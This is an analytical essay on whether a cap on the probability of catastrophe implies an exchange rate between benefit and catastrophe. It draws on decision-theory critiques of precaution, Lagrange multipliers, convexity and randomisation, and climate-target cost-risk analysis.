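*Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), by Daniel Steel and Bartha, extends the model to answer critics who had objected that the precautionary principle cannot explain how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes. If several equally bad catastrophes could happen, the decision maker minimises the expected number of them. If one catastrophe would make everything afterwards irrelevant, as extinction might, they minimise its probability.

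The model does not directly support the cap. It shows that someone can give up continuity and keep independence, but the resulting rule ranks Safe above Middle, and Timid above Safe. A defender of the cap has to give up independence as well, and needs a separate reason for doing so.

The practical arguments for the model carry over better. Bartha and DesRoches point out that the probabilities and utilities in a high-stakes decision may be too indeterminate for a standard calculation. They add that preferences may be discontinuous over the range of benefits anyone will realistically offer, even if some fantastic benefit would change the verdict. Steel and Bartha argue that an approximate rule may produce better results in practice than one that needs precise probabilities. Stefánsson accepts that they may be right in many important cases.

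Defenders of a cap can claim the same advantage, since a cap needs no estimate of the loss. But if estimates of the probability of catastrophe are off by a factor of two, nobody can tell Middle from Bold. The argument from rough data therefore supports a cap of about the right size much better than it supports refusing any benefit, however large, because of two chances in a million of catastrophe.

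### Lee-Stronach's rule

Lee-Stronach comes closer to defending a cap. His *Moral priorities under risk* answers critics such as Huemer, who hold that lexical theories cannot cope with risk. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains the difficulty with the example of a doctor who must choose between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease. Their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death has infinite disutility, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory permits the doctor to choose any of them.

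Lee-Stronach's remedy is to score deaths and lesser harms on separate dimensions, so that the doctor can compare the three chances of death and choose the smallest. He also lets the agent ignore sufficiently small risks, so that a tiny chance of death does not override everything else. As Stefánsson describes the rule, the agent divides a state's probability by that of the most likely alternative state, and may ignore the state if the result is below a threshold.

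With a threshold of 0.0001, this rule chooses Middle, as the cap does, but it handles the coin toss better than the cap. A half chance of Bold has a 0.0000505 probability of catastrophe, and the most likely alternative, tails, has a probability of 0.5. The ratio of the two is 0.000101, which is above the threshold, so the risk still counts and the government still prefers the gamble on Safe.

The rule works here because the coin halves both probabilities. If Bold had only a one in ten chance of going ahead, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.0000101, and the most likely state, in which nothing happens, would have a probability of 0.9. The ratio would be about 0.000011, so the government could ignore the risk and would prefer the gamble on Bold to the same gamble on Safe. Dividing by the probability of the most likely state therefore still violates independence, but in different cases.

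Smith warns that letting agents ignore small risks could, at worst, cause the whole framework to collapse, and notes that Lee-Stronach saw this danger too. Smith proposes defining ignorable risks by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. That may preserve lexical priority, but a defender of the cap can't easily adopt this definition, because the cap is a limit on probability.

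### Stefánsson's impossibility results

Defending a sharp cap may require giving up more than the axioms of expected utility theory. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proved that a rule very like a cap conflicts with conditions that seem much more modest. The proof assumes only that a social planner can judge some outcomes more likely than others, so a defender can't avoid it by objecting that nobody can put a number on the chance of catastrophe.

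The rule he tested applies when two acts could each lead to an equally bad catastrophe. If the likelihood is above a threshold for one act and not for the other, the planner must prefer the act that is not above it. He combined this rule with two conditions:

- *Weak Archimedes*: some increase in the likelihood of catastrophe can be at least counterbalanced by a better chance of ordinary goods, unless the likelihood was exactly at the threshold to begin with.
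- *Sub-alternative Dominance*: suppose we divide two policies into matching parts, all of which will happen. If the planner likes each part of Q at least as much as the matching part of P, the planner should like Q at least as much as P.

The dominance condition applies only if the parts don't interact, meaning that the relative likelihood and desirability of one part's outcomes don't depend on whether the other parts go ahead. He also assumed that it is possible to increase the likelihood of a catastrophe enough to cross the threshold. Given that assumption, no decision rule can satisfy the threshold rule and both conditions.

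Suppose two farming regions each use an old chemical with a catastrophe risk of 0.00001 and a benefit of 10. A new chemical would raise the risk to 0.00009 and the benefit to 20. A planner who caps the risk at 0.0001 prefers the new chemical when considering either region alone. For the two regions together, the new chemical's risk would be about 0.00018, which exceeds the cap, so the planner prefers the old one, with a risk of about 0.00002.

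The arithmetic is the same as in Huemer's argument about pairs of acts, but the conclusion concerns the planner's ranking as well as what is permissible. Stefánsson grants that violating this kind of dominance may not be incoherent in the way that ranking options in a circle is. He thinks the main problem is practical. A planner who wants to respect the threshold can't judge each chemical when a farmer applies to use it, and has to consider together every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval. He later added that many other rules for choosing over time also give conflicting answers when trivial harms add up, so this problem is not unique to precaution.

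Someone who accepts no trades between catastrophe and ordinary goods can escape the argument by rejecting Weak Archimedes. That reply isn't open to a defender of the cap, because allowing such trades freely below the limit is what makes the cap a compromise.

### Why not ignore small differences?

A defender troubled by the step from Middle to Bold could say that a difference in probability has absolute priority only if it is large enough. Stefánsson also tested this rule and found that it conflicts with Weak Archimedes and *transitivity*, the principle that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must prefer A to C.

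Suppose only differences of at least ten in a million have absolute priority, and three options have risks of zero, nine and eighteen in a million, with benefits of 10, 20 and 30 billion. The government prefers the option at nine to the one at zero, because the difference is too small to count and the benefit is greater. It prefers the option at eighteen to the one at nine for the same reason. But it prefers the option at zero to the one at eighteen, so its preferences form a circle.

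The philosopher Martin Peterson had proved a similar result, but he assumed that some benefit would exactly balance an increase in risk. Steel objected that nobody can find an exact balance using rough categories such as "some evidence" and "minimal evidence". Stefánsson's version avoids this objection because it only needs a benefit large enough to at least balance the increase in risk.

A vague threshold has the same problem. In his later paper, Stefánsson considers the lawsuits that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, for fear that it would create a black hole. If the courts ignored risks only up to a precise level, one more dissenting professor could raise the courts' estimate above that level and force CERN to abandon the experiment.

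If the level is vague, no single professor can make the difference, but preferences can become circular. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a series of deals, each of which increases national income and adds a tiny chance of extinction. The government prefers each deal to the one before, but it prefers the first to the last, because by then the risk is clearly too high. It can break the circle by declaring two neighbouring deals in the vague region both impermissible, but then it can't choose if those are the only two on offer. He admits that the example is unrealistic.

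Avoiding cyclic preferences gives the defender a reason to keep the cap sharp. A cap at a precise number creates a jump at the limit, but the preferences it produces never form a cycle when at least one option is within the limit.

### Do the axioms bind a public body?

Smith distinguishes two ways to read decision theory. On the first, it describes what is rational for a particular agent, given that agent's preferences and risk estimates. On the second, it gives moral guidance, using objective values and risk estimates that fit the evidence. Someone defending a government's cap can reply to the axioms on either reading.

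If the axioms concern an agent's own preferences, it is unclear why a government should satisfy them, since it chooses on behalf of people who differ in how much risk they will accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* counts respect for other people's risk preferences among the considerations that are hard to fit into a theory of such decisions. A legislature might settle on a cap that none of its members would have chosen alone. There is no obvious reason why a bargain between people with different utility functions should itself fit a utility function, so Borch's observation is much less damaging to a legislature than to an investor.

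If the axioms concern what is morally best, they apply to the correct ranking of options, and not necessarily to the procedure an official uses. Smith does not assume that an agent could always follow the decision rule that identifies the permissible options. A government could accept that the correct ranking satisfies continuity and independence, and still use a cap because its officials can apply one. It would have to admit that the cap sometimes gives the wrong answer, for example when it rules out an option with a large enough benefit.

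Neither reply removes the reversals. Arzac notes that the axioms about mixtures would be irrelevant if nobody could mix options. His example is a market where every asset has normally distributed returns, since a gamble between two such assets does not. Public bodies do face mixtures, because most of the projects they judge might fail or never start. They also publish their rules, so an applicant can seek a licence while funding is still in doubt, or submit a large project in parts. These failures of independence and dominance are therefore a bigger problem for an agency than for a private investor who follows the same rule but has no applicants.

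## How does a cap imply an exchange rate between benefit and catastrophe?

The hidden price that critics see in a binding cap looks easy to calculate. Choosing Middle over Bold costs the government 20 billion dollars and avoids two chances in a million of catastrophe, which works out at 10 quadrillion dollars per catastrophe. (A whole catastrophe is a probability of 1, so this is the price of a full unit of probability, although the government only ever buys tiny fractions of one.)

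But the same government chose Middle over Safe, accepting an additional 98-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for an extra 30 billion dollars. That comes to about 306 trillion dollars per catastrophe, less than a thirtieth of the other figure. If the cap puts a price on catastrophe, the two figures can't both be that price.

Whether a cap implies a single exchange rate depends on the government's options. If they form a smooth range, the two figures converge on one rate. If there are only a few, there may be no single rate.

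### The slope of the frontier

Suppose the technology comes in a continuous range of versions instead of three. For each probability of catastrophe p, some version brings the greatest benefit. The curve that shows this greatest benefit at each p is the *frontier*, B(p). Here is a simple one, in billions of dollars:

B(p) = 4000√p

Accepting no risk of catastrophe brings no benefit. Accepting a probability of one in a million brings 4 billion dollars, one in 10,000 brings 40 billion, and four in 10,000 brings 80 billion. More risk always brings more benefit, but doubling the benefit requires four times the risk.

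Under a cap of 0.0001, the government takes as much risk as the cap allows and collects 40 billion dollars. It would gain about 200 million dollars if it raised the cap by one in a million, and lose about 200 million if it lowered the cap by the same amount. The comparisons with slightly riskier and slightly safer versions now give the same rate, 200 trillion dollars per catastrophe.

School calculus gives the same answer. The slope of the frontier is

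B′(p) = 2000/√p

which is 200,000 at p = 0.0001. Since the benefit is in billions, that is 200,000 billion dollars, or 200 trillion, per unit of probability. This slope is the implied exchange rate at the cap.

### The Lagrange multiplier

The standard method for solving problems with a limit replaces the limit with a charge. For a cap t, we write

B(p) − λ(p − t)

and call it the *Lagrangian*. The government may now choose any p it likes, but it pays λ for each unit of probability above t and receives λ for each unit below. We then look for the charge at which the government stops at t of its own accord. At its best choice the slope of the whole expression is zero, so B′(p) = λ. For that choice to be t, the charge has to be B′(t), which is 200,000 in the example. This charge is the *Lagrange multiplier*.

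With a lower charge of 100,000, the government would choose a probability of 0.0004, four times the cap. With a higher charge of 400,000, it would choose 0.000025, a quarter of the cap.

The multiplier equals the slope of the frontier in more complicated problems too, as long as everything varies smoothly. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* contain a short proof. At the best choice p equals t, so the charge comes to nothing and the Lagrangian equals the benefit. Now raise t slightly. This can affect the Lagrangian in three ways:

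- The government switches to a slightly different option. This makes no difference to a first approximation, because the old option was already at the top of the curve, where the slope is zero.
- The multiplier changes. This makes no difference either, because the multiplier is multiplied by p − t, which is zero.
- The number t itself goes up, and each unit of t adds λ.

So the benefit rises by λ for each unit by which the government raises the cap.

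Economists call λ a *shadow price*. The notes explain the name with a firm that has a fixed stock of raw materials. The shadow price of a material is what the firm would pay for one more unit, which is the extra profit that unit would bring. Similarly, a government with a cap has a fixed amount of permitted probability of catastrophe.

What happens if the cap isn't binding? Suppose benefits stop growing at a probability of 0.00005, because everyone who wants the technology already has it. The government then has no reason to go further, whether the cap is 0.0001 or 0.0002, and a higher cap is worth nothing to it. The shadow price is zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the general rule, *complementary slackness*, which in this notation is

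λ(p − t) = 0

If the chosen option's probability of catastrophe is below the cap, the multiplier is zero. A cap that makes no difference to the choice therefore implies no exchange rate, so the critics' objection applies only to binding caps.

The multiplier is the rate at which the benefit changes for a *small* change in the cap. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that for a large change it only gives a bound. At a rate of 200,000 (200 trillion dollars per catastrophe), raising the cap from 0.0001 to 0.0004 should bring in at most another 60 billion dollars, and it brings in 40 billion. Lowering the cap to 0.000001 should cost at least 19.8 billion, and it costs 36 billion. The rate therefore gives the wrong answer for the total cost of a cap. In this example, the government receives 40 billion dollars for accepting a risk of 0.0001, an average of 400 trillion dollars per catastrophe, which is twice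 the rate at the cap.

### Choosing by price instead of by cap

Expected value in this notation is B(p) − pL. If L equals λ, this differs from the Lagrangian only by λt, which is the same for every option, so both have their maximum at the same p.

If a catastrophe would cost 200 trillion dollars, taking the 0.0001 risk that the cap allows has an expected value of 20 billion dollars (40 − 20). A quarter of the risk would give 15 billion (20 − 5), and four times the risk would give nothing (80 − 80). Someone who saw only this decision could not tell whether the government had a cap of one in 10,000 or thought that a catastrophe would cost 200 trillion dollars. If the government said that it had a cap and that a catastrophe would cost 100 trillion, its critics could point out that it was acting as though the cost were twice that.

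Control engineers use this equivalence to solve practical problems. Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, consider a robot moving through a space under random disturbances. The cap limits the probability that the robot leaves the safe region before a deadline. They replace the cap with a fixed penalty for failure and prove that, under certain assumptions, some size of penalty produces the best policy the cap allows.

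Their algorithm also shows how to find the charge:

1. Set the charge to zero and work out the best policy. If its probability of failure is within the cap, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a positive charge and work out the best policy again.
3. If the robot now fails too often, raise the charge in proportion to the excess. If it fails less often than the cap allows, lower the charge in proportion to the difference.
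4. Repeat until the probability of failure matches the cap.

*Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods* (Patil, Duarte and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, used the same charge but left its exact relationship to the cap for future work. The later proof assumes that some policy has a probability of failure strictly below the cap, that the random disturbances act through the same channels as the robot's controls, and that the cost of control matches the size of those disturbances. It also assumes that the probability of failure changes continuously as the charge changes. Patil and colleagues conjecture that this last assumption holds under mild conditions, but they do not prove it.

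In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) use a similar method for programs that learn by trial and error, adjusting the policy and the multiplier together during training. They prove that the method reaches a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change would improve. The resulting multiplier is a fair exchange rate for comparing this policy with similar ones, but a very different policy might still do better at the same rate.

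### Why the rate depends on the options

If the government tightens the cap a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the rate on the square-root frontier rises tenfold, from 200,000 to 2,000,000. We would expect the rate to rise, since a stricter government should be willing to give up more benefit to avoid a catastrophe.

The rate can also change when the cap doesn't. Suppose a new use for the technology doubles the benefit of every version, so that the frontier becomes 8000√p. One government keeps its cap at 0.0001, while another has no cap and always values a catastrophe at 200 trillion dollars. Before the change, both chose a probability of 0.0001.

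| | Probability of catastrophe | Benefit (billions) | Rate (trillions per catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments, before | 0.0001 | 40 | 200 |
| Fixed cap, after | 0.0001 | 80 | 400 |
| Fixed price, after | 0.0004 | 160 | 200 |

The government with the cap now turns down twice as much money for the same reduction in risk, although the catastrophe is no worse. The government with the price accepts four times the risk. So the implied rate depends on the available options as well as on the cap. When critics say that a cap of one in 10,000 values a catastrophe at some sum, they are also making a claim about the frontier.

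A regulator that applies the same cap to different industries can therefore lose benefit without reducing total risk. Suppose one industry has the original frontier, another has the doubled one, and each has a cap of 0.0001. Together they produce 120 billion dollars of benefit at a total risk of about 0.0002. If the regulator instead allowed the first industry 0.00004 and the second 0.00016, the total risk would be the same and the benefit would be about 126.5 billion. The equal caps waste about 6.5 billion dollars because they imply a price of 200 trillion dollars for a catastrophe in one industry and 400 trillion in the other. Setting the caps so that the two prices are equal eliminates this waste.

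### Every price gives a cap, but some caps give no price

The argument so far has assumed a smooth, concave frontier, but half of the equivalence holds without that assumption. For any list of options and any exchange rate λ, an option x with the highest value of B − λp is also the most beneficial option under a cap set at x's own probability. If some option y had more benefit and no more risk, it would have a higher value of B − λp than x, which is impossible because x has the highest.

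Arzac credits a theorem of this kind to Everett. According to the abstract of Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, multipliers work for any objective and any set of options, smooth or not. Everett calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, but warns that it may not find one.

The critics need the other half, that every binding cap corresponds to some price, and this is false. Safe, Middle and Bold are a counterexample. For Middle to have a higher expected value than Safe, the loss L has to satisfy

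40 − 0.000099L ≥ 10 − 0.000001L

so L is at most about 306,000. For Middle to beat Bold, the condition is

40 − 0.000099L ≥ 60 − 0.000101L

so L is at least 10,000,000. No loss satisfies both. An expected-value government chooses Bold if the loss is below 500,000 and Safe if it is above, and it never chooses Middle. At exactly 500,000, Safe and Bold both have an expected value of 9.5 and Middle has −9.5.

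We can see why by plotting the options with the probability of catastrophe on the horizontal axis and the benefit on the vertical axis. A straight line from Safe to Bold has a slope of 500,000. Middle, with a benefit of 40, lies well below this line, which is at a height of 59 at Middle's probability. Setting a price amounts to choosing a slope and sliding a line with that slope down from above. The first option it touches is the one chosen at that price. Whatever the slope, the line touches Safe or Bold before it reaches Middle. Options like Middle, which are not chosen at any price, are called *unsupported*.

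If Middle's benefit were 59.5, Middle would be just above the line, and it would be the best option at any exchange rate between 250,000 and about 505,000. Even then, the cap would imply a range of exchange rates instead of a single one.

### Approving and rejecting projects

Unsupported choices can arise whenever a government has to take each project whole or leave it. Suppose it has a cap of 0.0001 on the total risk and three independent applications:

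| Project | Probability of catastrophe | Benefit (billions) | Benefit per unit of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00006 | 30 | 500,000 |
| B | 0.00005 | 20 | 400,000 |
| C | 0.00005 | 18 | 360,000 |

The cap allows A alone, or B and C together, but not A with either of the others. B and C bring a total of 38 billion dollars and A brings 30 billion, so the government approves B and C.

No exchange rate would lead to this decision. A government using one would approve every project whose benefit per unit of probability of catastrophe exceeds the rate. Any rate low enough for C to pass is also low enough for A, which has the highest benefit per unit of probability. The government with the cap rejects A because of how the projects' risks fit within the limit.

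*A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* examines yes-or-no problems like this one, using a capital allocation example. It shows that multipliers can produce the best solution if and only if that solution is an extreme point, or corner, of the convex set of solutions available when projects are divisible. Approving B and C is not such a corner, because a government that could approve part of a project would start with A.

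### Arzac's three portfolios

Arzac found the same thing in his investor's choice between two risky assets. As the cap on the probability of ruin rises, the investor moves through three portfolios:

| Share in the first asset | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Two thirds | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| All | 0.75 | 1.12 |

With any cap from 0.55 up to 0.75, the investor chooses the middle portfolio. To prefer it to the first, they would have to count ruin as a loss of at most 0.08/0.20 = 0.4 units of wealth, but to prefer it to the third, they would have to count ruin as a loss of at least 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 units.

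Suppose the investor tosses a fair coin and takes the first portfolio on heads and the third on tails. The probability of ruin is 0.55, the same as for the middle portfolio, but expected wealth is 1.005 instead of 0.97. The coin toss is better for anyone who cares only about these two numbers.

This rules out the middle portfolio at any exchange rate between benefit and catastrophe. The coin toss is worth more than the middle portfolio, and its value is the average of the values of the two outer portfolios, so at least one of those must also be worth more than the middle one. Arzac points out that the argument doesn't require the coin toss to be available. He calls portfolios like the middle one inefficient, and suggests that an investor who accepts expected utility theory should use caps to list candidates, remove the inefficient ones, and then choose.

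The problem doesn't affect every market. Arzac shows that every portfolio a cap selects is efficient if asset returns are jointly normal and their means are above the survival level.

### A binding cap with a multiplier of zero

The frontier of Safe, Middle and Bold is a staircase, and a cap of 0.0001 falls on a flat step. If the government raises the cap to 0.0001005, it still chooses Middle and gains nothing. The slope of the frontier at the cap is therefore zero, although the cap costs the government 20 billion dollars.

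*Stochastic Programming with Probability Constraints* (Andrieu, Cohen and Vázquez-Abad, 2007) gives a more realistic case. An investor has to repay some capital with 15 percent interest. They can put part of the money in a safe asset that pays 20 percent, put part in a risky asset that pays 40 percent on average, and consume the rest. The probability that they can repay must be at least some stated level.

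When the required probability is low, the method works as it should. At a required probability of 0.24, the investor puts about half the money in the risky asset and consumes the rest. The multiplier is about 0.088, so raising the requirement by one percentage point lowers the investor's satisfaction by roughly 0.0009 units.

When the required probability of repayment is above 0.65, the investor gives up the risky asset and puts 95.8 percent of the money in the safe one, which is just enough to repay. Repayment is then certain, so slightly raising or lowering the requirement would change nothing, and the multiplier is zero. But the constraint has still changed the decision, because without it the investor would have held the risky asset.

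Here the constraint affects the solution even though its multiplier is zero, contrary to what complementary slackness leads people to expect. This happens because the probability of repayment jumps from 0 to 1 as the safe investment passes the amount needed. Andrieu and colleagues call such a constraint active but not saturated.

They had recommended constraints for goals that are hard to express in the same unit as cost, such as staying alive, and hoped to use the multiplier to measure how much depends on an "accepted, but arbitrarily fixed, level of risk". Their example shows that the multiplier can be zero even when a great deal depends on that level of risk. They restrict their method to required probabilities below 0.57 to be sure that it works.

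### Convexity

*Convexity* separates the good cases from the bad ones. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. The relevant set contains every combination of benefit and probability of catastrophe that the government can achieve, along with every worse combination, meaning one that is riskier or less beneficial.

For the square-root frontier, this set is convex. A line with a slope of 200,000 touches the frontier at the cap, and every other option lies below it. Options below the line have a lower expected value at an exchange rate of 200,000, so the option chosen under the cap is also the best one at that rate. For Safe, Middle and Bold, the set is not convex, and Middle lies in a dent in its boundary.

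Boyd and Vandenberghe call the equivalence *strong duality* and note that it usually holds for convex problems but not in general. A convex problem is guaranteed to have it if some option is strictly within the limit. Without such an option, the touching line may be vertical, as it is on the square-root frontier if the government sets the cap at zero. The frontier is infinitely steep there, so no finite exchange rate would make the government stop at zero.

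A smooth frontier isn't enough. Suppose the technology is of little use until it is widespread, and the frontier curves upward:

B(p) = 4,000,000,000p²

At a cap of 0.0001 the benefit is again 40 billion dollars, and the slope is 800,000. This is a correct price for a small change in the cap. But a government that valued a catastrophe at 800,000 billion dollars would score 40 − 80, or −40, at the cap. It would score zero by taking no risk at all, and 120 by accepting a risk of 0.0003. The risk allowed by the cap gives the worst possible score at the price the cap implies, because setting the slope of the Lagrangian to zero has found a minimum instead of a maximum. Reading a price off the slope of a frontier therefore requires checking which way the frontier bends.

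### Tossing a coin to fill the dent

Randomising can restore the missing exchange rate. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driver who may accept at most a 1 percent chance of failure. Path A has a cost of 20 and fails 0.5 percent of the time, while path B has a cost of 10 and fails 1.5 percent of the time. A driver who must choose a single path has to take A, but one who tosses a fair coin between the two has exactly a 1 percent chance of failure and an average cost of 15.

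Choosing between two options with a weighted coin makes every average outcome on the straight line between them available, so the set of possibilities becomes convex and a price exists. For the driver the price is 1,000 per failure, at which A costs 20 + 5 and B costs 10 + 15. Both total 25, so the driver is indifferent between the paths and can reasonably toss a coin. Ono and colleagues prove that, with a single cap, the driver never needs to mix more than two options. They also prove that the saving from mixing equals the *duality gap*, the difference between the best result under the cap without mixing and the bound that the multiplier method gives. Here the best single path costs 20 and the bound is 15, so the gap is 5.

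The same calculation for the government produces a strange policy. It can draw lots, with a 99 percent chance of approving Bold and a 1 percent chance of approving Safe. The overall probability of catastrophe is

0.99 × 0.000101 + 0.01 × 0.000001 = 0.0001

which is exactly the cap, and the average benefit is 59.5 billion dollars, against 40 billion for Middle. The implied price is 500,000, the slope of the line from Safe to Bold. So if the government is willing to draw lots, the critics are right that it has a price, and it is 500 trillion dollars per catastrophe.

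But this government has a cap because it finds Bold too dangerous, and the lottery would select Bold 99 times out of 100. It can avoid this by applying the cap to whatever option the lottery selects, which rules out Bold and leaves Middle as the best choice. Its decision then matches no exchange rate between benefit and catastrophe, so the critics' objection fails in its usual form. However, the government is then inconsistent in the same way as in the half-funded licence example.

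This matters more when each decision is large. With projects A, B and C, a government that drew lots would approve A and give B an 80 percent chance, for an average benefit of 46 billion dollars, which is 8 billion more than it gets by approving B and C. When a government judges many separate projects under one cap on their total risk, the best lottery can never beat the best decision without a lottery by more than the benefit of a single project, because the best lottery approves projects in order of their benefit per unit of probability of catastrophe and leaves at most one to chance. Rejecting that one gives a decision without a lottery that stays within the cap.

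A regulator with hundreds of small applications therefore comes very close to having an exchange rate between benefit and catastrophe, which its critics can calculate. A government that has to make one decision about a few versions of a dangerous technology may have no such rate. Its critics can still say what it gave up, but they can't derive from this a value for catastrophe that explains its choice.

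## What did climate economists find when they wrote the implied rate down?

Economists have worked out the implied rate in detail for one real cap, the international limit on global warming. At the 2011 UN climate conference in Durban, governments referred to emissions "consistent with having a likely chance" of keeping warming below 2 °C or 1.5 °C. Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, took "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66 percent. The target then caps the probability of *overshoot*, meaning warming above 2 °C at any time, at 34 percent.

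The 2 °C target needs a probability because no policy can guarantee meeting it. Nobody knows the exact *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, and very high values remain possible.

Neither the 2 °C limit nor the 66 percent probability of meeting it came from weighing costs against harms. Held (2020), in *Cost Risk Analysis*, traces the 2 °C to the natural range of temperatures over at least hundreds of thousands of years. That range would suggest a limit of 1.5 °C, but some confidence in modern civilisation's ability to adapt raises it to 2 °C, a round number. The 66 percent comes from the IPCC's definition of "likely". The two numbers are also partly interchangeable. In the model that Neubersch and colleagues used, a 2.5 °C target at 66 percent leads to the same policy as a 2 °C target at 42 percent.

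### The cheapest path under the target

Economists often apply such a target through *cost-effectiveness analysis*, which finds the cheapest path of emissions and investment that meets it. The analysis includes the cost of cutting emissions but not the harm from warming, because the target stands in for that harm.

In *Efficient climate policies under technology and climate uncertainty*, Held, Kriegler and colleagues used a chance constraint in MIND, a model of the world economy with a detailed energy sector. They found that a 75 percent chance of staying below 2 °C required drastic cuts in emissions and cost 0.8 percent of gross world product. Someone who thinks this cost is low can support the policy without knowing how much harm it prevents.

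But the analysis includes no explicit price for overshooting the target. The target may have a Lagrange multiplier, as a binding cap often does, but the economist doesn't have to report or defend it.

### Replacing the cap with a penalty

In 2011, Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues proposed *cost-risk analysis* in *Climate targets under uncertainty*. The method includes the rate in the calculation. They also designed it to account for what planners may learn later, which causes problems for cost-effectiveness analysis. Neubersch and colleagues then developed the method and applied it in a version of the MIND model.

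The planner no longer has a cap. Instead, for total emissions E, the planner minimises

C(E) + βR(E)

where C is the cost of cutting emissions, R is a measure of the risk of overshoot and β is the rate at which the planner trades one against the other. The economist first chooses a measure of risk, such as the expected number of degrees above 2 °C. The economist then adjusts β, much as the control engineers adjusted the charge for their robot, until the best policy has exactly a 66 percent chance of keeping warming below 2 °C.

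As an invented example, suppose warming in degrees equals θ × E, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 4, and limiting emissions to E costs 1/E percent of income. A two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C requires warming to stay below 2 °C for every θ below 3, so E is 2/3 and the cost is 1.5 percent of income.

At that point, raising emissions slightly would save income at a rate of 1/E², or 2.25 percent per unit. There is a one-in-three chance that θ is above 3, and its average value in those cases is 3.5, so expected overshoot would rise by 3.5/3, or about 1.17 degrees per unit. The planner would choose this point only if β is 2.25/1.17, or about 1.9. So the target implies that avoiding one degree of expected overshoot is worth about 1.9 percent of income.

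| Chance of staying below 2 °C | Cost of limiting emissions to E | Emissions allowed | β (percent of income per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in three | 1/E | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| Two in three | half as much | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Nine in ten | 1/E | 0.54 | 8.9 |

In the second row, β halves because cutting emissions has become cheaper while the target has stayed the same. Similarly, the rate under a fixed cap doubled when the technology's benefits doubled. If a government kept its target while solar panels became cheaper, each year it would seem to care less about overshoot.

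Economists disagree about the costs. *Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets* (2022) puts the cost of the 2 °C target at just under 4 percent of GDP in 2100, with considerable uncertainty. Held and colleagues' figure of 0.8 percent is a different measure, which accounts for at least part of the gap. But β depends on the cost of the last cuts needed to reach the target, so economists who disagree about that cost will derive different rates from the same target.

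### The climate model matters too

The rate also depends on assumptions about very high climate sensitivity. Held examines a distribution in which the probability of extreme values falls so slowly that the expected overshoot from one more unit of emissions is infinite. With any fixed β above zero, the planner would have to cut emissions as far as possible. To reproduce the 2 °C target, the economist has to let β shrink to zero. Taken literally, this means governments with a strict target place no value on avoiding overshoot.

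Held suggests either using a distribution with a thinner tail or, as he prefers, stopping the penalty from growing above some temperature, such as 5 °C of warming. He chooses 5 °C because the last ice age was about that much colder than today, so warming on that scale would lie outside human experience. The cap gives a finite rate, but it requires someone to choose another threshold.

The economist must also choose how to measure risk. Held proves that, under simplifying assumptions, different measures lead to the same policy once the economist has calibrated β to the target. In the invented example, a penalty on the square of the overshoot selects the same emissions, 0.67, if β is about 2.8. But warming of 4 °C, two degrees over the limit, counts as a loss of 3.9 percent of income under the original penalty and 11 percent under the squared one.

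The target therefore determines a rate only after the economist has chosen a model of costs, a model of the climate and a measure of risk. We can't infer from the target how bad governments think 4 °C of warming would be.

### Why a planner might give up at the line

Schmidt and colleagues originally measured risk by the probability of overshoot, which is the closest match to the cap. Neubersch and colleagues found that this measure can lead the planner to stop limiting emissions altogether.

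Suppose two planners learn that the climate is very sensitive, so that staying below 2 °C would cost 3 percent of income. They now know how much warming each policy would cause, so the probability of overshoot is either 0 or 1. One planner pays a fixed penalty of 2.5 percent of income for any overshoot, and the other pays 1.4 percent per degree.

| Peak warming (°C) | Cost of cutting emissions | Total with fixed penalty | Total with penalty per degree |
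|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 4.0 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 5.0 (no policy) | 0 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

The planner with the fixed penalty lets warming reach 5 °C. Once staying within the limit costs more than the penalty, that planner gains nothing by stopping at 2.5 °C, because the penalty is the same as at 5 °C. The planner with the penalty per degree stops at 2.5 °C.

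Neubersch and colleagues saw the first kind of behaviour in their economic model, where the planner switched abruptly to unrestricted emissions. People who support climate targets don't want this, so the economists adopted a principle they call the Axiom of Sacrifice Inhibition. Under this axiom, if the world has already emitted too much to meet its budget, the new budget should exceed the old one only by the unavoidable amount.

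The penalty must rise at a constant or increasing rate with emissions to guarantee this for any costs where each further cut costs at least as much as the last. The mildest penalty that qualifies is zero up to 2 °C and rises in proportion to any warming beyond that. In the full model, the penalty applies in every year that warming is above 2 °C, so a long overshoot is worse than a short one.

Held points out that the argument assumes the line is not a natural threshold. If some part of the climate system collapsed at 2 °C, there might be no case for further restraint afterwards. The 2 °C limit is only a precaution, so staying close to it is still worthwhile.

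If a catastrophe is a single event with no degrees, giving up once it is certain is reasonable, since no later effort can prevent it. But for a harm like warming, which has no natural threshold, penalizing only the probability of crossing a limit leads to the wrong policy, because it treats a tenth of a degree over the limit as just as bad as three degrees over.

### How closely the two methods agree

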